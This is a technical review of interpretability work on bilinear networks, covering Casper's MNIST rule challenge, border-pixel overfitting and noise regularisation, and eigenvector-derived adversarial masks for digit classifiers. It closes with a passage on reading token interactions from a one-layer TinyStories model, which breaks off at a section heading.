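For handwritten digits, nobody knows in advance what the right eigenvectors are, so a network trained on a known rule gives a better check. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper looks back on two puzzles he set in February 2023. He thought that interpretability researchers too often chose models and tasks that suited their methods, so he made the choice for them. For the first puzzle, he invented a rule that split the MNIST images into two classes, trained a small convolutional network on the labels, and asked others to recover the rule from the network. Entrants had the images but not the labels. He told them that the rule was simple and that the network classified 95.58% of the test images correctly, and he showed them a picture of a handwritten 1.

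The rule used the L1 distance to that picture, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Images at a small or large distance belonged to class 1, and those at a medium distance to class 0.

People often describe this rule as similarity to the 1 or to its complement, the same picture with light and dark exchanged. A little algebra shows why the two descriptions match. Let t be the target picture and x an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and suppose that t is purely black and white. Where t is 0, the pixel's distance from the target is x and its distance from the complement is 1 − x. Where t is 1, it is the other way round. The two distances always add up to 784, the number of pixels, so an image far from the 1 is close to its complement. The distance can also be written as

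Σ|xᵢ − tᵢ| = Σtᵢ − 2 x·(t − ½)

where t − ½ means subtracting ½ from every pixel. Apart from a constant, the distance depends on the image only through one dot product, s = x·(t − ½). The real target has some grey pixels along the edges of its stroke, so for the actual puzzle this is a close approximation.

### The first solution

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, recovered the rule during a hackathon. They began with the weights of the final step, which convert the values of 200 neurons into two class scores, and took the difference between the scores as their output direction. They then needed data, so they ran the MNIST images through the network and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Two directions accounted for roughly 90% of the neurons' variation, and the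 images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the two arms.

Next they generated an input image that strongly activates each neuron. Most of the important neurons fell into two groups, one responding to a shape like a 1 and the other to the same shape with the sign reversed. The 1 that Casper had supplied as a hint lay at the very end of one arm. The image at the end of the other arm was a 0, which did not help. They then tried the complement of the hint image, and it matched the second arm perfectly.

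The 0 makes sense in hindsight. The complement of a 1 is a bright field with a dark stroke through it, and no handwritten digit looks like that. The closest are digits with a lot of ink away from where the 1 has its stroke, such as a large round 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn settled on the criterion s above by trial and error, computing it in their pixel units. They assigned an image to class 0 if s lay between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 otherwise. This agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, about as well as one could hope, since the network itself departed from the true rule on about 4% of them.

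They also sorted the neurons into 48 detectors of the 1, 31 detectors of its complement and 121 that did nothing, and tested the mechanism by changing the neurons' values. Setting a group to zero failed as a test, because the complement detectors have a resting value below zero, so zeroing them pushed almost every image into class 1. Setting neurons to their lowest value over the dataset worked. Removing the 1 detectors this way reduced performance on images similar to the 1 to chance and barely affected the others, and removing the complement detectors did the reverse. Finally, they used causal scrubbing, which replaces each neuron's value with its value on a different image for which their account predicts the same behaviour. The network kept 93% to 94% of its answers.

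Casper confirmed the rule and called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regretted the hint because it had let one person find the rule by playing with the model, without any interpretability work. But he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

### One squared dot product for both halves of the rule

A year later, Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task and decomposed the matrix for its True output minus its False output. Every time, they found one large positive eigenvalue and others at or close to zero. Plotted as an image, the leading eigenvector shows the target 1, with its stroke in one colour and its surroundings in the other. Two other eigenvectors, one with a positive eigenvalue and one with a negative eigenvalue, seem to fit quirks of the training images, the negative one by penalising diagonal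 shapes. Both disappear with stronger regularisation.

The convolutional network needed two groups of detectors because each of its neurons responds only in one direction. With squaring, one detector is enough. Take an image of four pixels, with the target t = (1, 1, 0, 0) and the complement (0, 0, 1, 1). The eigenvector v = t − ½ = (½, ½, −½, −½) has a dot product of 1 with the target and −1 with the complement, and both squares are 1. An image that half matches each, such as (1, 0, 1, 0), gives ½ − ½ = 0. Squaring suits this rule, although it caused trouble in the digit pictures by merging two slants of a 1 into one eigenvector.

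### Why this network needed biases

Pearce and colleagues left biases out of their other networks because they made no difference to performance, but biases helped greatly on this task. The activation of a positive eigenvector is never below zero. In the four-pixel example, the score for True minus False is 1 for the target, 1 for the complement and 0 for the image in between, so the network never outputs False. A bias of −0.5 changes the scores to 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the network outputs False for the image in between.

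A digit classifier doesn't need such a constant because every class has its own strokes as evidence, whereas here False means everything else. Without a bias, the network has to build a substitute for the constant from quantities that are roughly equal for all images, such as the square of the total ink. Pearce and colleagues call these quadratic invariances and found that they generalise poorly, which is a serious problem when the answer depends on a precise threshold. The L1 distance also changes with overall brightness, which a bilinear network without biases ignores, so such a network couldn't represent Casper's rule exactly in any case.

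Biases do a second job that the four-pixel example hides. The class 0 range that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found isn't centred on zero. Its midpoint is −12,533.5 and it extends 4,771.5 to either side, so their criterion for class 1 is the same as

(s + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5²

The network has to shift the dot product s before squaring it. Both ends of the range of s are negative, so the square of s alone would be largest at only one end.

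For a single neuron with biases b and c, the product expands to

(w·x + b)(v·x + c) = (w·x)(v·x) + (c w + b v)·x + bc

which contains the usual interaction of pixel pairs, a linear term and a constant. Appending a 1 to the input, b to w and c to v puts all of this into one symmetric table with an extra row and column. The corner entry is bc, and the rest of the new row and column holds half the linear term, ½(c w + b v). Each eigenvector of the enlarged matrix has one extra entry β, and its activation is λ(v·x + β)². The shift of 12,533.5 is an entry of this type, and the threshold can sit in the corner. In the trained network, Pearce and colleagues found a negative bias contribution, as a threshold requires.

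In principle, a bilinear layer with biases can approximate any logical operation on two binary inputs and most ordinary arithmetic. Pearce and colleagues found that trained layers often rely on quadratic invariances instead.

### How far the two solutions can be compared

Pearce and colleagues point out that the earlier solution required the dataset and a hint, while theirs extracts the rule from the weights alone. That's true, but the two teams solved different problems. Casper asked for an explanation of a network he had already trained, and the eigenvector method doesn't work on that network. Pearce and colleagues trained a new network of a type they could decompose, so their result doesn't help explain an existing convolutional network.

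They also already knew the rule, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had published the year before, and it is easier to recognise a 1 and its complement in a blue and red picture when one expects them. The decomposition did not depend on this knowledge, and with only two classes there was only one sensible output direction to choose. But nobody has shown the picture to a reader who didn't know the rule.

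The task also suits the method unusually well. Written in terms of s, the rule compares a single shifted square with a threshold, which is nearly what a bilinear layer with one important eigenvector computes. A rule with three separate ranges, or one that depended on whether a loop in the digit was closed, would have been a harder test.

Pearce and colleagues say that the leading eigenvector "computes the exact similarity we want", but they give no accuracy for it alone. They also describe the hidden rule as cosine similarity, which divides by the brightness of the image, while Casper's rule was L1 distance. The eigenvector would look much the same under either rule. It shows the template and that both extremes of similarity count, but the analyst still has to work out the exact measure and the thresholds.

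For his second puzzle, Casper trained a one-layer transformer on pairs of whole numbers labelled by a program that combined square roots, remainders and several conditions. He accepted Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's explanation of the network, although it didn't include the program. The network seemed to label each pair by interpolating between nearby examples, without learning the program. A different architecture would not necessarily prevent this. Pearce and colleagues did not try a bilinear version of the puzzle. Their decomposition would describe exactly what one bilinear layer computes, but if the layer had also learned to interpolate, its eigenvectors would describe the interpolation.

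## Can overfitting be seen in the weights and turned into adversarial inputs?

A network overfits when it learns quirks of its training set that don't hold for new data. In the network that learned Casper's hidden rule, two weak eigenvectors fitted such quirks. They are easier to spot in MNIST digit classifiers. Some appear in the eigenvector pictures as strong colours near the border, where digits almost never have ink. Pearce and colleagues used the border weights to build patterns that make the network misread an image.

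### Large weights on blank pixels

In June 2024 Pearce and colleagues compared networks trained with and without regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting accidental features of its training data. Without it, the eigenvector pictures look speckled and have large values around the border. The researchers suspected that the network had overfitted to a few outlier images with ink where other digits have none.

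A network could overfit through pixels that rarely have ink. The embedding matrix E has one column of weights for each pixel, and the gradient that a training image contributes to a column is proportional to the brightness of that pixel, so an image leaves the column unchanged if the pixel is blank. Suppose a border pixel has ink in 100 of the 60,000 training images, and one of these is an odd-looking 3 that the network gets wrong. Training can fix the mistake by putting a large weight on that pixel in favour of 3. The other 99 images may contribute gradients that oppose this weight, but the remaining 59,900 don't, because the pixel is blank in them.

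Some pixels, such as those in the corners, are blank in every training image. Their weight columns never receive a gradient, so without weight decay they keep their random starting values, which may account for part of the speckle. These values do no harm on MNIST, but they affect the scores if someone adds ink in a corner.

Accuracy on held-out images can show that a network has overfitted, and pictures of the weights also show where. A viewer still has to know that digits rarely reach the border to recognize overfitting there.

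### How noise removes them

The June remedy was "latent noise", Gaussian noise added to the input of every layer during training, with a standard deviation 0.33 times that of the input. The large border values disappeared, and validation accuracy rose from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay smoothed the fine speckle but lowered accuracy. A network trained with both was as accurate as one trained with neither, and its pictures were the cleanest.

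Pearce and colleagues concluded that many different sets of weights classify digits equally well, and that regularisation may favour the more readable ones. If so, the clean strokes come partly from how the researchers trained their networks. The eigenvector formula is just as exact for an unregularised network, but that network computes something messier.

In October they added noise to the image alone and trained networks at five strengths, from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 97.6% without noise, 98.1% at the next two strengths, then 97.8% and 97.2%. For comparison, they give the norm of an average digit as 0.3, which must be a typical value per pixel, because the full vector of 784 pixels has a norm of about 9. Noise of strength 1 leaves a digit badly distorted but still recognisable. The pictures from the weights looked more like digits as the noise increased, so the network with the most digit-like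 pictures was not the most accurate.

The quadratic formula shows why noise works against border weights. Let M = EᵀQE be the interaction matrix for one digit, written in terms of pixels, and add to the image p a noise vector n whose entries are independent, with standard deviation σ. The score becomes

(p + n)ᵀM(p + n) = pᵀMp + 2pᵀMn + nᵀMn

and for Gaussian noise its variance is

4σ²‖Mp‖² + 2σ⁴ Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ²

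The last sum runs over all pairs of pixels, including pairs that are blank in p. Without noise, a weight on a border pixel has no effect on most images, because the pixel is blank. With noise, the weight makes the score fluctuate on every image but helps on only a few, so training tends to shrink it.

### Which other methods help

Pearce and colleagues tried several other forms of regularisation in October. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, gave lower accuracy and less readable pictures than Gaussian noise. Perlin noise, which adds smooth random patches, did worst and did not remove the overfitting. Noise on the internal activations had no measurable effect, although they point out that their networks are shallow. This suggests that the June improvement came mostly from the part of the latent noise that reached the image.

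Dropout, which sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training, also had little effect on the overfitting, even at rates above 0.5. The researchers suspect this might change in larger networks or ones with little spare capacity.

The researchers also tried augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Shifting the digits made the eigenvector pictures smoother and stretched them in all directions. With shifts of up to seven pixels, the same pattern appeared in several eigenvectors at different positions, which raised the rank. This is expected because an eigenvector compares the image with a picture in a fixed position, so a stroke that can appear in several places needs several eigenvectors. Rotation made the pictures broader, which the researchers illustrated with the digit 5 because a rotated 0 hardly changes. Blurring made them slightly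 smoother. Without added noise, none of the three removed the border patterns, though shifts and blurring smoothed them.

| Augmentation at its strongest | Accuracy without input noise | Accuracy with input noise of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| Shifts of up to 7 pixels | 96.8% | 96.7% |
| Rotation of up to 40 degrees | 97.5% | 97.4% |
| Blur with a width of 1 | 97.0% | 97.8% |

Milder settings did better. Small shifts without noise gave 98.0% accuracy, and small shifts or rotations combined with noise gave 98.2%, the best result in the comparison. These differences are too small to choose a method by accuracy alone, but the pictures differ a great deal.

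Gaussian noise probably works because it adds an independent random value to every pixel of every image, which penalises both fine and coarse weight patterns. Dropout can only remove a signal, so a blank pixel stays blank and its weight is still not penalised. Perlin noise does reach the border, but its patches are smooth, so a weight pattern that alternates quickly between positive and negative nearly cancels them.

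The two papers disagree slightly about weight decay. In the June paper, it visibly cleaned up the pictures, while in the October paper it "does not significantly impact the eigenvectors" and mainly shrinks the small eigenvalues. The training schedules may explain the difference. Both studies used AdamW, which multiplies every weight at each step by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay setting. With the June settings, 20 epochs take 12,000 steps, enough to shrink a weight that receives no gradient about 400-fold. With the October settings, they take about 590 steps and leave such a weight at 55% of its starting value. Both figures ignore the gradual fall in the learning rate, which weakens the decay. Leftover random values on blank pixels would therefore mostly vanish in the June networks and mostly survive in the October ones.

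### Does noise lower the rank?

The October paper contradicts itself on how noise affects the eigenvalue spectrum. The main text says that more noise produces "a lower-rank eigenvalue spectrum" and cites an appendix on sparsity as evidence. But that appendix reports that input noise increases the number of important eigenvectors, while weight decay reduces it.

In an appendix, Pearce and colleagues measure the effective number of nonzero entries in a list as the square of the sum of absolute values, divided by the sum of squares. A list of ten equal nonzero numbers scores 10, and a list with a single nonzero number scores 1. They apply this measure to the eigenvalues to count important eigenvectors, and to the top five eigenvectors to count the pixels they use. They plot both counts as heat maps over noise and weight decay. The colour scales run from about 280 to 400 of the 784 pixels, and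 from 0 to 180 of the 512 eigenvalues.

The heat maps' titles and the appendix discussion put the eigenvectors on the left, but the caption puts the eigenvalues there. The mistake in the main text may come from reading the left-hand map by its caption, which would turn "noise reduces the number of pixels" into "noise reduces the number of eigenvalues". The appendix is the better source because it describes the measurement that the main text cites.

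There is also a theoretical reason to believe the appendix. Noise should spread the evidence over more eigenvectors, while weight decay should concentrate it in fewer. The noise term in the variance above adds up the squares of all the entries of M, which equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues. If ten strokes could serve equally well as evidence, using all ten at strength 0.1 makes this term a tenth as large as using one at strength 1. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. A neuron that contributes a term of strength λ has an output weight and two input vectors whose sizes multiply to λ, so the smallest possible sum of their squares is 3λ^(2/3). The smallest possible penalty for ten terms of strength 0.1 is therefore about 2.2 times that for one term of strength 1.

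The measure overstates the rank when there are many tiny eigenvalues. If ten eigenvalues are 1 and the other 502 are 0.01, the effective number is 22, although the ten large ones have nearly all the effect. An effective number of 100 or more is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that ten eigenvectors per digit preserve most of the accuracy.

### Building a mask

An adversarial mask is a fixed pattern that an attacker adds to any input image to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong class. Adding the leading positive eigenvector for 3 would raise the scores of other digits as well as 3, because different eigenvectors overlap, since a 3 shares curves with an 8 and a 5.

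Pearce and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern that excites one eigenvector and leaves the others alone. They took the top ten positive eigenvectors, with pixel pictures v₁ to v₁₀, and stacked them as the rows of a matrix V. The pseudoinverse of V, a generalisation of the matrix inverse to tables that aren't square, is

V⁺ = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹

as long as no picture is a combination of the others. It contains one mask mᵢ for each eigenvector, with vᵢ · mᵢ = 1 and vⱼ · mᵢ = 0 for each of the other nine. Of all the patterns with this property, mᵢ is the shortest.

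Take images of two pixels and two eigenvectors, v₁ = (1, 0) for digit A and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for digit B. Their dot product is 0.6, so VVᵀ has rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Its inverse has rows (1.5625, −0.9375) and (−0.9375, 1.5625), which gives

m₁ = 1.5625 v₁ − 0.9375 v₂ = (1, −0.75)

As required, v₁ · m₁ = 1 and v₂ · m₁ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The eigenvector v₁ has no weight on the second pixel, but the mask subtracts ink there to cancel what would otherwise be an overlap with v₂.

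If both eigenvalues are 1, the image (0.6, 0.8), a perfect B, scores 0.36 for A and 1 for B. Adding half of m₁ gives (1.1, 0.425), which scores 1.21 for A and still 1 for B, so the network classifies the image as A. Adding v₁ instead, scaled to the same length as half of m₁, raises both scores, to 1.50 for A and 1.89 for B, so the network still classifies the image as B.

This also explains why a mask doesn't have to look like its digit. The mask m₁ has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with v₁. If the two eigenvectors overlapped by 0.95, the similarity would fall to 0.31, and the mask would have to be 3.2 times as long as v₁ to have the same effect. With ten overlapping eigenvectors, most of what makes one look like a 3 is also in the others, and the pseudoinverse removes it. In Pearce and colleagues' example, the eigenvector resembles a 3 but the mask doesn't.

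The ten eigenvectors are all positive, so the mask may also excite negative eigenvectors of the target digit, which lower that digit's score. It is unclear from the description whether the ten come from one digit or from all of them. If they belong only to the target digit, the mask could also raise the scores of other digits, which was the original concern.

The mask's effect also depends on the sign of v·p, because adding a mask with strength α changes the eigenvector's activation from λ(v·p)² to λ(v·p + α)². If v·p is −1, a mask of strength 1 reduces the activation to zero, and only a strength above 2 raises it beyond its starting value. The same mask can therefore raise the activation on one image and lower it on another, unless the mask is strong or most images have the same sign of v·p.

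### What the masks did to the classifier

Pearce and colleagues tested masks for the digit 3 on a network trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15. They averaged over masks from the top three eigenvectors and compared them with versions with randomly shuffled pixels. The real masks reduced accuracy "significantly more" and made the network answer with the adversarial digit more often. For a network trained without noise, they used only the outer part of the mask and again report a stronger effect than with random masks. An appendix shows more masks for networks trained without noise and with noise of 0.15 and 0.3.

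The evidence that the masks steer the network towards a chosen digit is stronger than the evidence that they lower accuracy. Any pattern will ruin accuracy if it is strong enough, because the scores are quadratic and the pattern eventually outweighs the image. The network then gives every image the class it would give the pattern alone. A shuffled mask does this too, but that class would be the chosen digit only by chance.

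Shuffling the mask is an easy baseline to beat. It preserves the mask's length and range of values but turns it into speckle, which a network trained with Gaussian noise has learned to ignore. A harder baseline would be a smooth pattern of the same length, such as the average 3 minus the average of the other digits. This pattern can be made without any knowledge of the network, so a mask that beat it would show that reading the weights had helped the attacker.

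The noise in these tests was also weaker than the 0.5 that the researchers list as their usual setting for MNIST, if the two numbers are on the same scale. Noise removes the weights that the border masks use, so the masks would probably be less effective against the more heavily regularised networks used for the clean stroke pictures.

The description mentions no limit on the pixel values of the altered image. In the two-pixel example, the mask subtracts from the second pixel. On a real digit, subtracting from a blank background pixel would give it a negative value, which no scanner can produce. Clipping the values to between 0 and 1 would make the test more realistic and would probably weaken the masks.

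### How much of this needs no data?

Pearce and colleagues say that they construct the masks "without training or any forward passes", where a forward pass means running the network on an input. This is accurate for the basic mask, because the eigenvectors, their ranking by eigenvalue and the pseudoinverse all come from the weights. Only measuring the mask's effect takes forward passes.

Finding adversarial patterns from the weights alone is unusual. In *Art of Singular Vectors and Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018) also looked for a single pattern that fools an image classifier on most inputs. They computed it from the Jacobians of hidden layers, which describe how much each of a layer's outputs changes when each input changes slightly. In an ordinary network the Jacobians differ from image to image, so the method needs a sample of images. With only 64 images,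 they built patterns that fooled networks more than 60% of the time. A bilinear layer's Jacobian also depends on the input, since the gradient of xᵀQx is 2Qx, but Q itself is fixed, so its eigenvectors can be computed without any images.

The border mask uses data. Pearce and colleagues applied it only to outer-edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of samples, which have to be identified by counting over a dataset. The count needs no forward pass, and someone who knows that MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame could guess the region well enough, but either way the information comes from outside the weights. Choosing a mask's strength also requires outside information, because it depends on how bright typical images are.

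Restricting a mask to the border can also undo the effect of the pseudoinverse. If only the second pixel in the earlier example counted as border, the restricted mask would be (0, −0.75). Its dot product with v₁ is 0 and with v₂ is −0.6, so adding it to an image would change the image's dot product with v₂ but not with v₁, the opposite of what was intended. Avoiding this would require recalculating the pseudoinverse from the border parts of the pictures. Pearce and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

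An attacker who has the weights could also use gradients to tailor an attack to each image, which takes little compute for a network this small. The masks are more useful as a test of the decomposition than as an attack. The algebra guarantees that a mask raises its eigenvector's match by a known amount, and the tests show that this is often enough to change the answer, which also depends on all the other eigenvectors. The tests are weaker evidence that people have described the eigenvectors correctly, since a mask for the digit 3 works without looking like a 3.

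### Non-robust features or plain overfitting

Pearce and colleagues connect their masks to an explanation of adversarial examples from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). On this account, images contain patterns, called non-robust features, that predict the class even on new images but that a small change can reverse. A network trained for accuracy uses these patterns, so an attacker can fool it by reversing them. This would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since both learn the same patterns from the same kind of data.

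Pearce and colleagues call their masks a "toy realization" of this idea because the masks follow directions that are predictive but not robust. This description fits the masks made from complete eigenvectors reasonably well. Those eigenvectors respond to real strokes and are similar across training runs, so their masks might well transfer between networks, though the researchers did not test this.

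The border mask fits the description of a non-robust feature less well, because such a feature has to help on new images, and Pearce and colleagues describe the border patterns as overfitting. When they trained with noise, the border weights disappeared and accuracy rose from 97.6% to 98.1%, which would be surprising if the weights were useful. Noise changes other things too, so a cleaner test would be to blank the border of every test image and see whether the unregularised network gets worse. If it doesn't, the border pattern is just an error that can be exploited.

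Later work on the thesis of Ilyas and colleagues allows for both kinds. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Border masks could be tested in the same way. If the border weights are mostly random initial values, masks made from them should fail on a second network that was initialized differently. If the border weights come from a few odd digits in the training set, the masks should partly transfer to any network trained on the same images.

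*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes a closer parallel to the border pixels, a "tilting attack" that deliberately makes a trained network more sensitive to directions in which the training data vary little, without affecting its performance on test data. Border pixels are such directions, and an unregularised classifier becomes sensitive to them by accident. The paper also reports that altering as little as 0.1% of the training data was enough to plant a chosen, imperceptible trigger in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For MNIST, 0.1% would be 60 images.

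Weights that depend on so few images may also reveal something about those images. Pearce and colleagues foresee only one misuse of their method, which is extracting details of the training data from a network more efficiently. They suggest running the method during safety evaluations to catch such leaks.

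## What can be read from a one-layer TinyStories model?

Language models are harder to interpret from their weights than image models. Weights on words can't be displayed as a picture the way weights on pixels can, and attention mixes information from different positions before the MLP multiplies anything. In June 2024, Pearce and colleagues started with about the smallest transformer that can write a children's story, which has one attention layer followed by one bilinear layer. They looked up single token interactions in its weights, then computed eigenvectors for a few output tokens. They call these results preliminary.

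### A model designed for reading

The model has a width of 1,024, eight attention heads and 3,072 bilinear neurons. The bilinear layer holds 9.4 million of the model's 22 million parameters. After training on about two billion tokens, the model writes grammatical stories with thin plots. In one sample, a girl sees a big red ball in the sky and wants it, so her mother takes her to the store, where they find one. Pearce and colleagues say that deeper models with fewer parameters easily do better.

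The weights are readable because the model has only one attention layer and one bilinear layer. The bilinear layer receives only token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens), some of which attention heads have moved from earlier positions, and its output goes straight to the unembedding. The inputs and output of every interaction therefore correspond to tokens.

The model has no biases or normalisation. Normalisation would rescale the MLP's input by an amount that depends on the whole text, so an analyst could only approximately add up contributions from different parts of the network. Leaving it out didn't affect validation loss and barely changed the researchers' interpretations.

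They also made their own tokenizer, which lower-cases everything and ignores spaces, so "Girl" and "girl" are one token. Most common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces, and "##" marks a piece that continues a word. The vocabulary of 4,096 tokens allows about 17 million token pairs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) read the weights of transformers that had attention but no MLPs. Their vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gave 2.5 billion token pairs for a single head.

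### Splitting the score of the next token

Their method was to multiply out the network's formula until each term follows one path from input tokens to an output score. Sharkey extended this to a bilinear MLP. In the simplest case, a single head attends to a single earlier token. Let b be the embedding of the current token, a the vector that the head makes from the earlier token, and p the share of its attention that the head gives to that token. The MLP's input is then x = b + pa. If u is the unembedding direction of a possible next token and Q is its interaction matrix, that token's score is

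u·x + xᵀQx = u·b + bᵀQb + p u·a + 2p aᵀQb + p² aᵀQa

| Term | Path | Tokens it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| u·b | Embedding straight to unembedding | Current and next |
| bᵀQb | Current token multiplied by itself in the MLP | Current and next |
| p u·a | Attention head straight to unembedding | Earlier and next, with p set by the text |
| 2p aᵀQb | Earlier token multiplied by the current one in the MLP | Earlier, current and next, with p set by the text |
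| p² aᵀQa | Earlier token multiplied by itself in the MLP | Earlier and next, with p set by the text |

With more heads and a longer text, the formula also contains products of different earlier tokens.

Everything in it can be computed from the weights except p. A head divides its attention among all the tokens so far using a softmax, so p depends on the whole text, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. We can tell from the weights what an earlier token would do once a head had moved it, but not how often the head does so. The TinyStories model has this ordinary kind of attention, but *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) replaces the softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns. Each attention layer then becomes a polynomial of degree five in its input, so a weight-based analysis can cover the attention too.

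### Pairs of tokens

The direct path u·b can only predict the next token from the current one. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with no layers does best when this path approximates the log-probabilities of bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens. In larger models, the path often represents pairs that general grammar doesn't explain, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

A bilinear layer adds a second contribution, bᵀQb. One can compute it for every pair of current and next tokens by rewriting each next token's interaction matrix so that its rows and columns stand for input tokens instead of internal dimensions. The diagonal then contains each token's interaction with itself. The diagonals for all 4,096 possible next tokens form the columns of a table with one row per current token, and the direct path can be added to this table exactly. The table is still not quite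 complete, because a head can also attend to the current token, and that contribution depends on p.

Pearce and colleagues use "girl" as their example, and the tokens the model associates with it are typical of TinyStories. The ten tokens with the highest scores after "girl" are "named", "who", "nodded", "called", "hugged", "touched", "names", "cried", "s" and "name". (The "s" is probably a plural ending, since the tokenizer makes the apostrophe in "girl's" a separate token.) The column for "girl" shows which preceding tokens raise its score most. These are "little", "the", "young", "small", "poor", "good", "birthday", "another", "first" and "kind".

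The second list ranks preceding tokens by how much each one raises the score of "girl". Pearce and colleagues describe them as the most likely preceding tokens, but a ranking by likelihood could differ, because the softmax compares next tokens only for the same current token. If "birthday" adds 3 to the score of "girl" and 6 to the score of "party", "girl" remains an unlikely next word after "birthday", however high "birthday" ranks in the "girl" column. Counting the pairs in the training stories would show how much the two rankings differ.

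Bilinear layers are also least necessary for reading word pairs from a language model. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a linear map fitted between the embeddings and the unembedding, in place of all the layers, could often recreate bigram predictions. The correlation was above 0.90 for the ordinary models GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B. But that map has to be fitted, while the bilinear table gives the MLP's contribution exactly.

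### Word pieces with several endings

To see how the two contributions differ, Pearce and colleagues listed the 20 strongest pairs in each, using a different model with a width of 512 and no regularisation. The 20 pairs on the direct path all have different first tokens, and most of these tokens have one obvious continuation, such as "other" after "each" (2.41) or "you" after "thank" (1.82).

In the MLP's list, five word pieces account for 15 of the 20 pairs. "st" appears six times, in pairs that form "stalk", "stace", "stale" and "stained", among others, and "capt" appears three times. "pre" appears twice and has several sensible continuations, including "##cisely", "##pare" and "##fer". Pearce and colleagues conclude that the embeddings learn the clearest bigrams while the MLP concentrates on those that depend on context. They also find that the MLP is strongly involved in punctuation.

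The diagonal can't resolve the ambiguity, though, because bᵀQb is the same in every text. It raises "##alk" and "##ale" after "st" whether the story is about a beanstalk or old bread. Only the terms with earlier tokens can favor one over the other, so the diagonal shows which word pieces the MLP works on but not how it selects between them. The researchers say that the MLP "tends to overcompensate" on these pieces.

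Some strong pairs make little sense, such as "##ac" after "somet". Pearce and colleagues suggest that noise or the low rank of the interaction matrices may be the cause, but leave the question for later work. Low rank could have this effect because thousands of tokens share a few hundred dimensions, so raising the score of one ending also raises the scores of endings with similar unembedding directions, even if those endings don't form a word.

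### Adding an earlier token

A skip-trigram is a pattern of three tokens in which the first can be some distance before the other two. A head in an attention-only model can learn such patterns only in a restricted form, because the earlier and current tokens determine how much the head attends, but the earlier token alone determines which next tokens it favours. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, which must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

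The term 2p aᵀQb doesn't have this restriction, since Q is different for every next token and multiplies the earlier token by the current one. Suppose the head adds 2 to both "mind" and "bay" whenever "keep" came earlier. After "in", the bilinear layer could add 1 to "mind" and subtract 1 from "bay", giving scores of 3 and 1, and do the reverse after "at". The formula allows such corrections, but Pearce and colleagues don't report looking for them.

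To read these patterns, one picks a next token and a head, passes every possible earlier token through that head's matrices, and computes aᵀQb with every possible current token. For each head, this gives a table of 17 million weights that can be sorted by size.

### Opening and closing quotation marks

Pearce and colleagues did this for the quotation mark, which in these stories only opens or closes reported speech. For the head they label 0.2 (head 2 of layer 0, counting from zero), 99 of the 100 largest weights pair a verb of speech with a comma or a colon, the pattern that comes just before someone in a story starts to speak. The largest are for "saying", "shouts", "say" and "says" followed by a comma, at 3.64 to 3.79.

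Several heads help to close quotations. The strongest is head 0.5, whose largest weights pair an earlier quotation mark with punctuation.

| Earlier token | Current token | Weight towards a quotation mark |
|---|---|---|
| quotation mark | comma | 18.67 |
| quotation mark | exclamation mark | 15.27 |
| quotation mark | colon | 14.89 |
| quotation mark | question mark | 13.18 |

These weights are about four to five times as large as those of head 0.2, although the effect on a prediction also depends on how strongly each head attends. Head 0.5 also promotes a new quotation after an earlier one. The model uses the same token for opening and closing marks, and a comma can come before either, so the largest weight in the table is consistent with both closing a quotation and opening a new one. Some pairs further down the list fit neither, such as a quotation mark followed by "wasn" or "because",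 each with a weight of about 5.

The count for head 0.2 is the best-supported result for this model. The researchers sorted the weights and counted, so they could not pick only the good examples, and the pattern is easy to check against English. But the count doesn't show that bilinear layers have an advantage over attention alone, because a head that looked back from commas to verbs of speech could produce the same behaviour without an MLP. It also doesn't show how much of the model's skill with quotation marks comes from these pairs. Researchers could test this by setting the pairs to zero and measuring how often the model still opens a quotation in the right place.

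### Why "swim" needed a comparison

Individual weights are easy to look up but reveal little about the layer's overall behaviour. To study that behaviour, Pearce and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of the interaction matrix for a single output token, "swim". They write on their summary page that the first feature fired on text about the sea and the second was mostly grammatical. One positive eigenvector responded to phrases such as "love to", which almost any verb can complete. A negative one responded to the start of "let's", where the next token has to finish the contraction, so no verb fits.

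These eigenvectors explain why the model expects a verb, but not why it expects "swim". The researchers therefore subtracted the average unembedding direction of nine other verbs ("run", "climb", "eat", "see", "smell", "walk", "fly", "sit" and "sleep") from that of "swim". Subtracting output directions also subtracts their interaction matrices, so any interaction that raises all ten verbs equally cancels. If "love to" adds 3 to "swim" and an average of 2.5 to the others, 0.5 remains.

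Because of the softmax, the total score of "swim" minus the average score of the other nine verbs is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "swim" to the geometric mean of the other nine probabilities. This difference depends on which verbs are compared. If the list included "dive", "splash" and "float", much of the evidence about water would also cancel.

### What the eigenvectors respond to

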